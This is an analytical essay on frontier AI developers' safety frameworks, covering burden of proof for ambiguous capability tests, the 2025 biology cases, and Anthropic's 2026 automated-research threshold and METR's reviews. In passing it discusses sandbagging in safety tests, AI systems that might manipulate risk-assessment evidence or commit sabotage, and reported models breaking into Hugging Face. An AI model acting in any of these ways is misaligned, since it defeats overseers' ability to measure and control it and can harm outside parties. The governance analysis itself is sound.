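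A defender of Anthropic's procedure could argue that the notice is not really late, because the LTBT's regular briefings cover training, test results and safeguards, so a Risk Report should not surprise the trustees. The reports also recur every three to six months, so an objection that may come too late for one decision can still influence the next. This argument is fairly convincing for risks that build up slowly across several models. It is weaker for a single dangerous launch, because the company could hold a briefing in January, make a decision in March and hold the next briefing in April without breaking the policy.

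Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's nonprofit can remove the company's directors. The threat of removal may well deter an executive from hiding a serious danger. But removal is too drastic for the more common case, where reasonable people disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. Few boards would dismiss a chief executive over one disputed test, so an executive who knows this has little reason to fear removal.

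The most practical objection to making every launch wait for a board or trust meeting is the delay. Directors and trustees have other work, developers release models often, and a Risk Report takes time to read. The company could lose weeks to its competitors, and directors and trustees might start approving papers they had not properly read. Speed is also essential when a model is already doing something dangerous. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms is meant for such cases.

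That example supports letting people stop a model without asking the board. It gives much less support to letting executives start using one without telling the board, since the danger usually comes from going ahead too soon. The need for speed is also a better argument against requiring the board's approval than against requiring that it be informed. Anthropic already circulates a draft of each Risk Report among its staff and usually shows it to outside experts. Sending that draft to the board and the LTBT at the same time would not delay the decision, and it would keep outside experts from seeing the analysis before the people who oversee the company do.

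Earlier notice also has drawbacks. Drafts contain mistakes, and trustees who receive every draft may miss the one that matters. Executives could later cite the board's silence as consent. An overseer who helped to shape a decision may find it harder to criticise afterwards. A company could limit these problems by sending only the near-final report, a few days before the decision, and stating that it is not seeking approval. The overseers would then have time to object, and the executives would remain responsible for the result.

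Notice before a launch would still not cover risks that arise during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company said it was working on a framework to codify this. If OpenAI also sent those documents to the SSC, the committee could object while the model was still in training, months before customers depended on it.

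## What the frameworks assume when a test result is unclear

Even a board that hears about a model in time may receive test results that do not settle whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much more work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this gap a "grey zone". Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026, but the post gives his personal views, not the company's. A model can stay in the grey zone through several launches, so a framework needs a rule for what the developer assumes in the meantime.

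### Why the results are often unclear

Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has reached it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours each. A model that fails at these tasks cannot do a researcher's whole job, but one that completes them may still be far from able to do it. If a model completed them, Anthropic therefore only had to start testing for the full threshold and have stronger security nearly ready. Such tests need few resources and are reliable while models are weak, but they stop being informative as models improve and the developer most needs an answer.

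A low score can also be misleading, because the testers may have failed to draw out an ability that a determined attacker would find. Version 2.2 therefore required Anthropic's staff to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. Staff also had to consider what attackers could add, such as expert prompts, further training and software that lets a model use tools. They had to leave a margin for improvements in the months after the test, since someone might steal the model and adapt it. Anthropic conceded that these effects were very hard to estimate.

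A model may perform below its ability in tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the term "sandbagging" for a model that performs significantly differently in safety tests than under real conditions. If OpenAI finds this, it must either test in a way that overcomes the problem or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The problem could get worse as developers hand more of their work to AI systems. Anthropic's current policy warns that systems able to automate research might also produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and might be capable of manipulating the evidence.

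Better evidence often takes a long time to gather. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company should ideally finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month. A randomised trial, in which some people work with the model and others work without it, can take far longer, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

Even perfect data would leave some questions open, because the thresholds are written in words. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The framework doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how hardened they must be. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several experts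 told Fortune that the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). OpenAI first declared a model Critical more than a month later. That model was Astra, but Axios attributed the breach to a different unreleased model (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One break-in is weak evidence that a model can defeat "many" systems, but it could be enough for the second definition if the attack was novel and the target well defended.

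The High level below it has similar problems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the cybersecurity wording vague and notes that it depends on "automating" attacks, even though a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything.

A numerical threshold can still leave a result unclear. Anthropic now considers its threshold for automated research met if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. Its example starts from a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two such years of progress fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Applying this test requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic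 revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The two burdens of proof

A framework can treat a model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, or it can take a precautionary default and treat the model as over the threshold until someone shows that it is below. Two companies could have identical models and evidence but different rules. Suppose the models do well enough on every rule-out test that danger can't be ruled out, experts disagree, and a laboratory trial won't finish for eight months. The company with the first rule can launch now without new safeguards, while the company with the precautionary default must add them before launching and might learn in eight months that they unnecessarily blocked thousands of legitimate questions from biologists.

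The choice of default also affects how hard a developer looks for danger. If a model counts as safe until shown dangerous, the developer benefits from careless testing, because a danger nobody finds triggers no new requirements. Under a precautionary default, careless testing leaves expensive safeguards in place, so the developer has a commercial reason to pay for better tests. It also has a reason to prefer tests that are likely to clear the model, so the quality of the required evidence is important.

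#### Illustration: how likely must a crossing be?

The costs in this example are invented. Let C be the cost of applying safeguards to a model that turns out to be below the threshold, and L the loss from omitting them when the model is above it. Correct decisions add no cost. If the probability that the model has crossed is p, applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and omitting them has an expected cost of p × L. Applying them is cheaper when

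(1 − p) × C < p × L, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

Suppose wrongly omitting safeguards costs $200 million, twenty times the $10 million cost of wrongly applying them. The company should then apply them whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a 5% probability, the expected cost is $9.5 million with safeguards and $10 million without. At 4%, it is $9.6 million with safeguards and $8 million without, so the company should leave them out.

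| L compared with C | Apply safeguards if the probability of crossing exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

This is a strong case for the precautionary default when the harms are catastrophic and the safeguards are moderately priced. A company that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would be acting as if the two mistakes were equally bad. The formula is less useful for setting an exact cutoff, because the available tests can hardly distinguish a 3% chance from an 8% one. It also leaves out a third option, delaying the launch to gather more evidence.

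### Anthropic's old default and its replacement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on predefined tests and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024 because it had concluded that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It instead required an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

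Version 2.2 kept this approach. The test was whether a model was "unlikely to reach" a threshold unless widely accessible methods of improving finished models advanced surprisingly. To show this, staff had to do four things:

- identify the most likely and serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm;
- produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills;
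- show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get useful results from it;
- forecast informally whether further training or better techniques would change the results before the next full round of tests.

Under the policy, if Anthropic determined that it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then had to apply the next set of safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need still stronger ones. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that this might last for "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. It therefore accepted that some models might get safeguards they did not need.

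The default applied only to models that underwent the full assessment. Anthropic required one only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last it had fully assessed, meaning an improvement equivalent to at least four times the computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements from later training and better techniques. Below that level, the company needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) asked for them. The chief executive and the RSO decided whether the case was good enough, and the policy gave no numerical threshold for "unlikely". An executive who considered a 15% risk unlikely could have cleared a model that, with the figures in the illustration, clearly needed safeguards.

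Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed the general default, and version 3.4 does not restore it. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that its models fit the definition, so an unclear result does not count as a crossing. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but does not commit to doing so alone. This recommendation is the closest successor to the old burden of proof.

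The recommendation becomes a commitment if Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses the research threshold and the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make the strong argument itself and delay its work as needed. But it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether this situation applies. The company is therefore free to go ahead when it is unsure about competitors, even if it is also unsure about the model.

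Some thresholds are still worded cautiously. The threshold for misaligned AI applies when it is "plausible" that a system could carry out sabotage with lasting catastrophic effects, even if Anthropic does not find this probable. Similarly, the company only has to find it plausible, not proven, that automation caused a doubling of AI progress. Anthropic also promises to keep its existing protections against novices making chemical or biological weapons, so a new unclear result on that threshold should make little difference. The loss of the general default matters most for abilities that would require protections Anthropic does not yet have.

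### OpenAI's lower bound and Google DeepMind's margin

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats a single attempt to measure a model's abilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because better tools and techniques may later reveal greater abilities in the same model. It also says that some of its tests can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot confirm that it has. The final "holistic judgment" therefore draws on expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests themselves.

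OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" in its decisions about acceptable risk. For example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence that one had. This practice is close to Anthropic's old default, but OpenAI's wording is weaker because it describes what the company has done, whereas Anthropic wrote that it "will act" in a certain way. OpenAI followed the practice again with Astra in August 2026, but if it didn't do so for another model, a critic would struggle to show that it had broken a promise.

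Google DeepMind's safety margin, the gap between its alert thresholds and its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), works well against the risk that a model improves between tests. But a model that reaches an alert threshold does not count as having reached the CCL, and the framework gives less guidance on what to assume if the follow-up assessment is inconclusive. The tracked level for stealthy models does have a default for unclear results, because its definition depends on what the company could not rule out.

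| Framework | Operative words | What an unclear result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | Anthropic must apply the next safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (automated research) | "if we determine" | The threshold does not count as met |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "we have treated models as crossing a capability threshold" | OpenAI may treat the threshold as crossed, as it has before |
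| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "When a model reaches an alert threshold for a CCL" | Google DeepMind must assess the model and plan a response |

Other developers may face a similar burden under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites a measure that allows companies following the code to proceed only if they determine that a model's systemic risks are "acceptable". An unclear result alone does not meet that condition, so the company has to make a positive case. But the company makes the determination itself, and can find a risk acceptable without being sure which side of a threshold the model is on.

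### Whether costly consequences discourage an honest finding

A precautionary default depends on the people who apply it, and they may have strong reasons not to. According to Karnofsky, the next thresholds in Anthropic's old policy were widely understood to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky thought it would also have done the public little good, because a pause based on inconclusive evidence would have looked like a false alarm.

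The result, according to Karnofsky, was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he feared the effect on its judgement. Version 3.0 was meant to relieve this pressure by separating the description of a risk from the penalty for finding it. A Risk Report must state the level of risk, whatever it is, and Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when it does not trigger an excessive self-imposed penalty. Williams and Freund also list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the new version, alongside its main argument that a developer acting alone would fall behind.

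The illustration shows why the pressure is plausible. Suppose L is still twenty times C, but the company bears all of C and only a tenth of L, because most victims of a catastrophe would be people outside the company. Its break-even point then rises from 4.8% to 33%. If the safeguards also become ten times as expensive, because they now include a long pause, it rises to 83%. With safeguards that expensive, even an impartial judge who counted all of L would want a probability of 33% before acting. Some of the reluctance that Karnofsky describes would thus be reasonable caution about an expensive mistake, and some would come from the company's interest in avoiding the expense.

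The main objection to Anthropic's solution is that it removes the protection along with the consequence. Williams and Freund argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They expect that a report admitting such a risk but defending the launch would provoke much less reaction than a broken promise. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic writes that the if-then structure was, for many people, the central safety reason for having such policies. Another worries that if no company has to prove its risks are contained, going without that proof will become standard in the industry.

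Karnofsky replies that public goals can still motivate a company, since missing them embarrasses it and can count against staff in performance reviews. Williams and Freund worry less than they might because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. If they are right, the old default offered less protection at the higher thresholds than its wording suggested.

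Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem lies more in how much a threshold requires than in the default. In May 2025 the same policy led it to add safeguards on inconclusive evidence, even though they took work from many teams and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models became harder to misuse than they would have been without a policy very much like this one. Those safeguards were difficult but achievable, while the protection required at later thresholds was out of reach. The incentive objection is much stronger for those later thresholds, so it is a better argument for changing what they require than for dropping the default everywhere. The evidence for the pressure also comes mostly from one insider, who had pushed for the change for about a year.

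Anthropic's current policy mentions two ideas that could reduce the pressure without giving up the protection. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible for automated research. A company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold when it faces a series of moderate expenses instead of a single ruinous one. Anthropic also says that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. An outside judge would not pay for the safeguards and could apply the same burden of proof to competitors, which would ease much of the worry about falling behind. But this would require an institution with authority over all the leading developers, which no company can create through its own policy.

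## Models whose developers could not rule a threshold out

Between May and August 2025, three developers each tested a model that might have been able to help people make biological weapons. None had proof that it could, but all three strengthened their protections anyway. In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether AI was speeding up the company's own research enough to cross a different threshold. That decision took much longer, and the evidence was harder for outsiders to check.

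### Three biology cases from 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. A good written plan does not show that a novice could carry it out in a laboratory, but Anthropic found that it could no longer rule the threshold out, as it had for every earlier model.

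Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) were responsible for the decision. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections, including classifiers (separate AI filters that block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security. The later randomised trial that Karnofsky described did not settle whether the danger was real.

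According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that over eleven months, contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models without its bioweapon filters.

OpenAI faced a similar question in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had placed a model at that level, though it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its safeguards included training the model to refuse risky requests, running automated monitors for biological dangers and taking action against users who broke the rules. A month earlier, OpenAI had warned that it expected its coming models to reach High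 in biology. In August it treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, again without definitive evidence.

Also in August 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems, reached the company's alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company judged that the model had enough technical knowledge to be useful at some stages of making a weapon, but could not yet tell whether it had reached the higher Critical Capability Level (CCL). It took precautions while it continued testing. In November 2025, it concluded that the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that CCL, so the alert had come well before the danger it was meant to signal.

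### The test for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI has automated part of the research. The second situation has three conditions:

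- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate;
- automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity;
- if the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has to measure the doubled rate against two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Because of the second baseline, a recovery from a slow year should not count as a doubling. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, so it can find the threshold met before any finished model shows it.

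In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross this threshold if AI merely offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that the rate of progress would halve without AI, and AI tools exactly make up the loss. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an ever faster pace.

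### The reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about internal use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

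METR also identified a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on full automation even though AI could speed up research substantially before it replaced any researchers. METR recommended other kinds of evidence that would indicate progress earlier.

The next report appeared on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report also discussed Model 2, an internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model line, and reported that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

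In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version, which METR could also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

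METR used the private report's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times for one leading indicator. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been equally accurate for a speed-up of 1.3, so readers could not tell whether the figure was close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR conducted its reviews under its own arrangements with Anthropic.

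### METR's measurements

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", meaning Anthropic's test for accelerated research. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

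The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the period up to October. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, training data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

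Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) reports a wide range of estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team |
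| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's comparison period also differs from the baselines in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. The policy measures a doubling against the fastest sustained pace, so a doubling from that slower level would not necessarily qualify.

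Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make that explanation much less convincing. Mowshowitz also notes that the estimates rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 times in one system card to about 1.7 in another and then to METR's 1.9.

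The policy was easier to apply to the cause of the acceleration than to its size. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. But the policy requires only that automation plausibly made a substantial contribution, and an 80% estimate meets that condition even if it is much too high.

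#### Why faster researchers do not settle it

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this can be consistent with progress only doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

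In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, threefold from computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress raises the yearly gain to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must account for the other 27-fold, which equals three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. In this simple model, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the initial speed-up in labour at about four to nine times. The company may by now need about ten times as much labour to sustain the new pace as easy ideas run out, which is close to what the staff reported.

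In the same model, a company can be far from the threshold even when its staff already feel much faster. If AI quadruples the value of their labour, algorithmic progress doubles in speed, and algorithms improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. With three times the computing power, the total gain is 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can prepare ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail. Based on METR's public findings and the policy's wording, Cotra nevertheless concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

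### The filings and the system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it described the threshold in its prospectus and two amendments. Zinner compared these documents with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then the company's newest model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
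| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to identify an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two statements, made a day apart, cover different subjects, though they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic assessed a single model in the system card and its overall rate of progress in the filing. It based the filing's determination on that rate and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it accepts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

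Suppose, for example, that a capability index normally rises by 10 points a year. With the newest model included, the trend is 18 points a year, so the company has not yet observed a doubling. But results from models still in training lead it to expect a rate of 21 points. The company can then find the threshold met while maintaining that its newest model does not show a doubling.

Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 also did not seem close to meeting the other test, which was replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers.

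It makes sense to let a company act on a forecast, because a benchmark result appears only after the company has done the research that produced the model. A rule that required a confirmed trend would always take effect late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators".

However, outsiders can hardly check a forecast. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Overall, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

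Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's RSO, made a similar argument. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The argument for secrecy is serious here, because a method that speeds up AI research could help a careless competitor. But secrecy also means that the public knows less about this threshold than about any other, even though it is the one for which Anthropic most needs outside scrutiny.

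The announcement was easy to miss. Two days after the determination, Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed a threshold, but does not require it to announce a finding about its overall progress before the next report. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

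### What the determination sets off

Anthropic wrote in the 10 November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, attaches two main sets of duties to the threshold.

The compulsory outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports applies only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research threshold. The determination was about expected progress and did not designate a current model. On a literal reading, Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report in February without a compulsory review, as long as it maintained that none of the models in the report had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic also wrote that the threshold is "intended to reflect our definition of highly capable models", which suggests that the determination and the "highly capable"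 label should apply together. The Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide which reading is right, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can avoid the question by requesting a review.

A compulsory review would give the reviewers more freedom than METR had in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Under the policy, reviewers have to protect only confidential information, but that can still cover a great deal, as the November redactions showed.

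The other duties depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic must have | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work as needed |
| Competitors have strong protections | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its work as needed |
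| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first row can apply to a determination based on forecasts, because it covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The evidence about competitors poses a harder problem. If one rival has weak protections and may soon have a highly capable model, neither of the first two rows applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong protections. Anthropic could then go ahead on its own judgement when a race is most dangerous, though it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that these commitments do not cover.

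Anthropic also has plans for this threshold that don't depend on what competitors do. It intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. The detailed targets are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments".

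### Why the biology findings were easier to make

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could respond to an unclear biology result with tools they already had, such as filters. A filter affects a fairly small share of requests, and a company can exempt trusted scientists or adjust the filter if it blocks too much. A mistaken finding would have annoyed some customers and taken staff time, but would not have stopped the company from building its next model. Google DeepMind had even less reason to resist such a finding, because saying that a model has reached an alert threshold does not commit the company to the view that the model is dangerous.

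No comparable tool exists for accelerated research. For that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly at SL4, a level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, to keep out even attackers backed by leading states. It also recommends controls that would prevent any insider, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. The evidence also differs, because a biology test can compare people with and without the model, but nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that doesn't use AI.

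The change in the default therefore had practical consequences. In August, Anthropic wrote privately that the acceleration had plausibly already exceeded a factor of two. Under a default like the one in version 2.2, it would then have had difficulty clearing its models. Counting the threshold as met from the coverage date of 15 July would have brought the finding forward by 118 days. This might have been a false alarm, since most of the researchers involved thought the threshold had probably not been crossed by July, and the old policy would have made a false alarm burdensome.

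On the other hand, Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met based on a forecast, before it had observed a doubling from its current models. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company will be more honest about a danger if the finding does not force it to stop work. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, and a company can be sued for leaving out of a prospectus a risk that matters to investors. Anthropic's candour may have been due as much to legal caution as to the design of its safety policy.

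## What must happen when safeguards are not ready

A model can cross a threshold months or years before its developer has the required safeguards. The frameworks provide for five main responses:

- Interim measures are temporary protections that the developer uses until the required safeguards are in place, such as blocking every answer on a dangerous subject.
- Restricted access means that only some people can use the model, for example vetted security researchers.
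- Withdrawal takes a model away from people who are already using it.
- A halt to training stops the developer from making the model or its successors more capable.
- Going ahead with a published justification means training or releasing the model anyway and explaining publicly why the benefits outweigh the risks.

The right response depends on which safeguard is missing, because each response protects against a different danger. Withdrawing a model stops customers from misusing it, but a thief could still copy its weights from the company's servers. Halting training keeps the danger from growing but leaves the existing model in use.

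### Anthropic's sequence until February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out a sequence of responses for models that needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not provide these protections immediately, it had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

| Response | If protection against misuse was missing | If security against theft was missing |
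|---|---|---|
| Interim measures | Block answers, switch to a weaker model for some subjects, or make monitoring more sensitive | Store the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else |
| If interim measures were not enough | Withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold | Delete the weights |
| Further training | Could continue | Pause training of any model at least as capable |

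The interim measures had to be faster or simpler to put in place than the full safeguards but give the same level of assurance. For instance, a company without a precise biology filter could have its model refuse every question about viruses. This would protect the public as well as the filter would, but it would also block legitimate scientists' questions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could approve such measures, and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers.

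Anthropic thought it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights, because interim measures would usually be available. The rule on training was stricter. Staff had to compare each new model in training with the model that needed the stronger security. If the new one was at least as capable, they had to pause its training until the security was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient. The company also promised to warn its teams about possible pauses and to run exercises to prepare for them.

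This sequence covered only ASL-3. Anthropic had not yet defined the protections for its higher thresholds, but it promised to do so before training or deploying any model that reached them.

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 removed the sequence, and Anthropic makes no general promise in version 3.4 to pause training, withdraw a model or delete its weights. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unconditional commitments, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections.

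In most cases, the policy relies on published justification. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and why. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if it adds little to the total risk given competitors' models.

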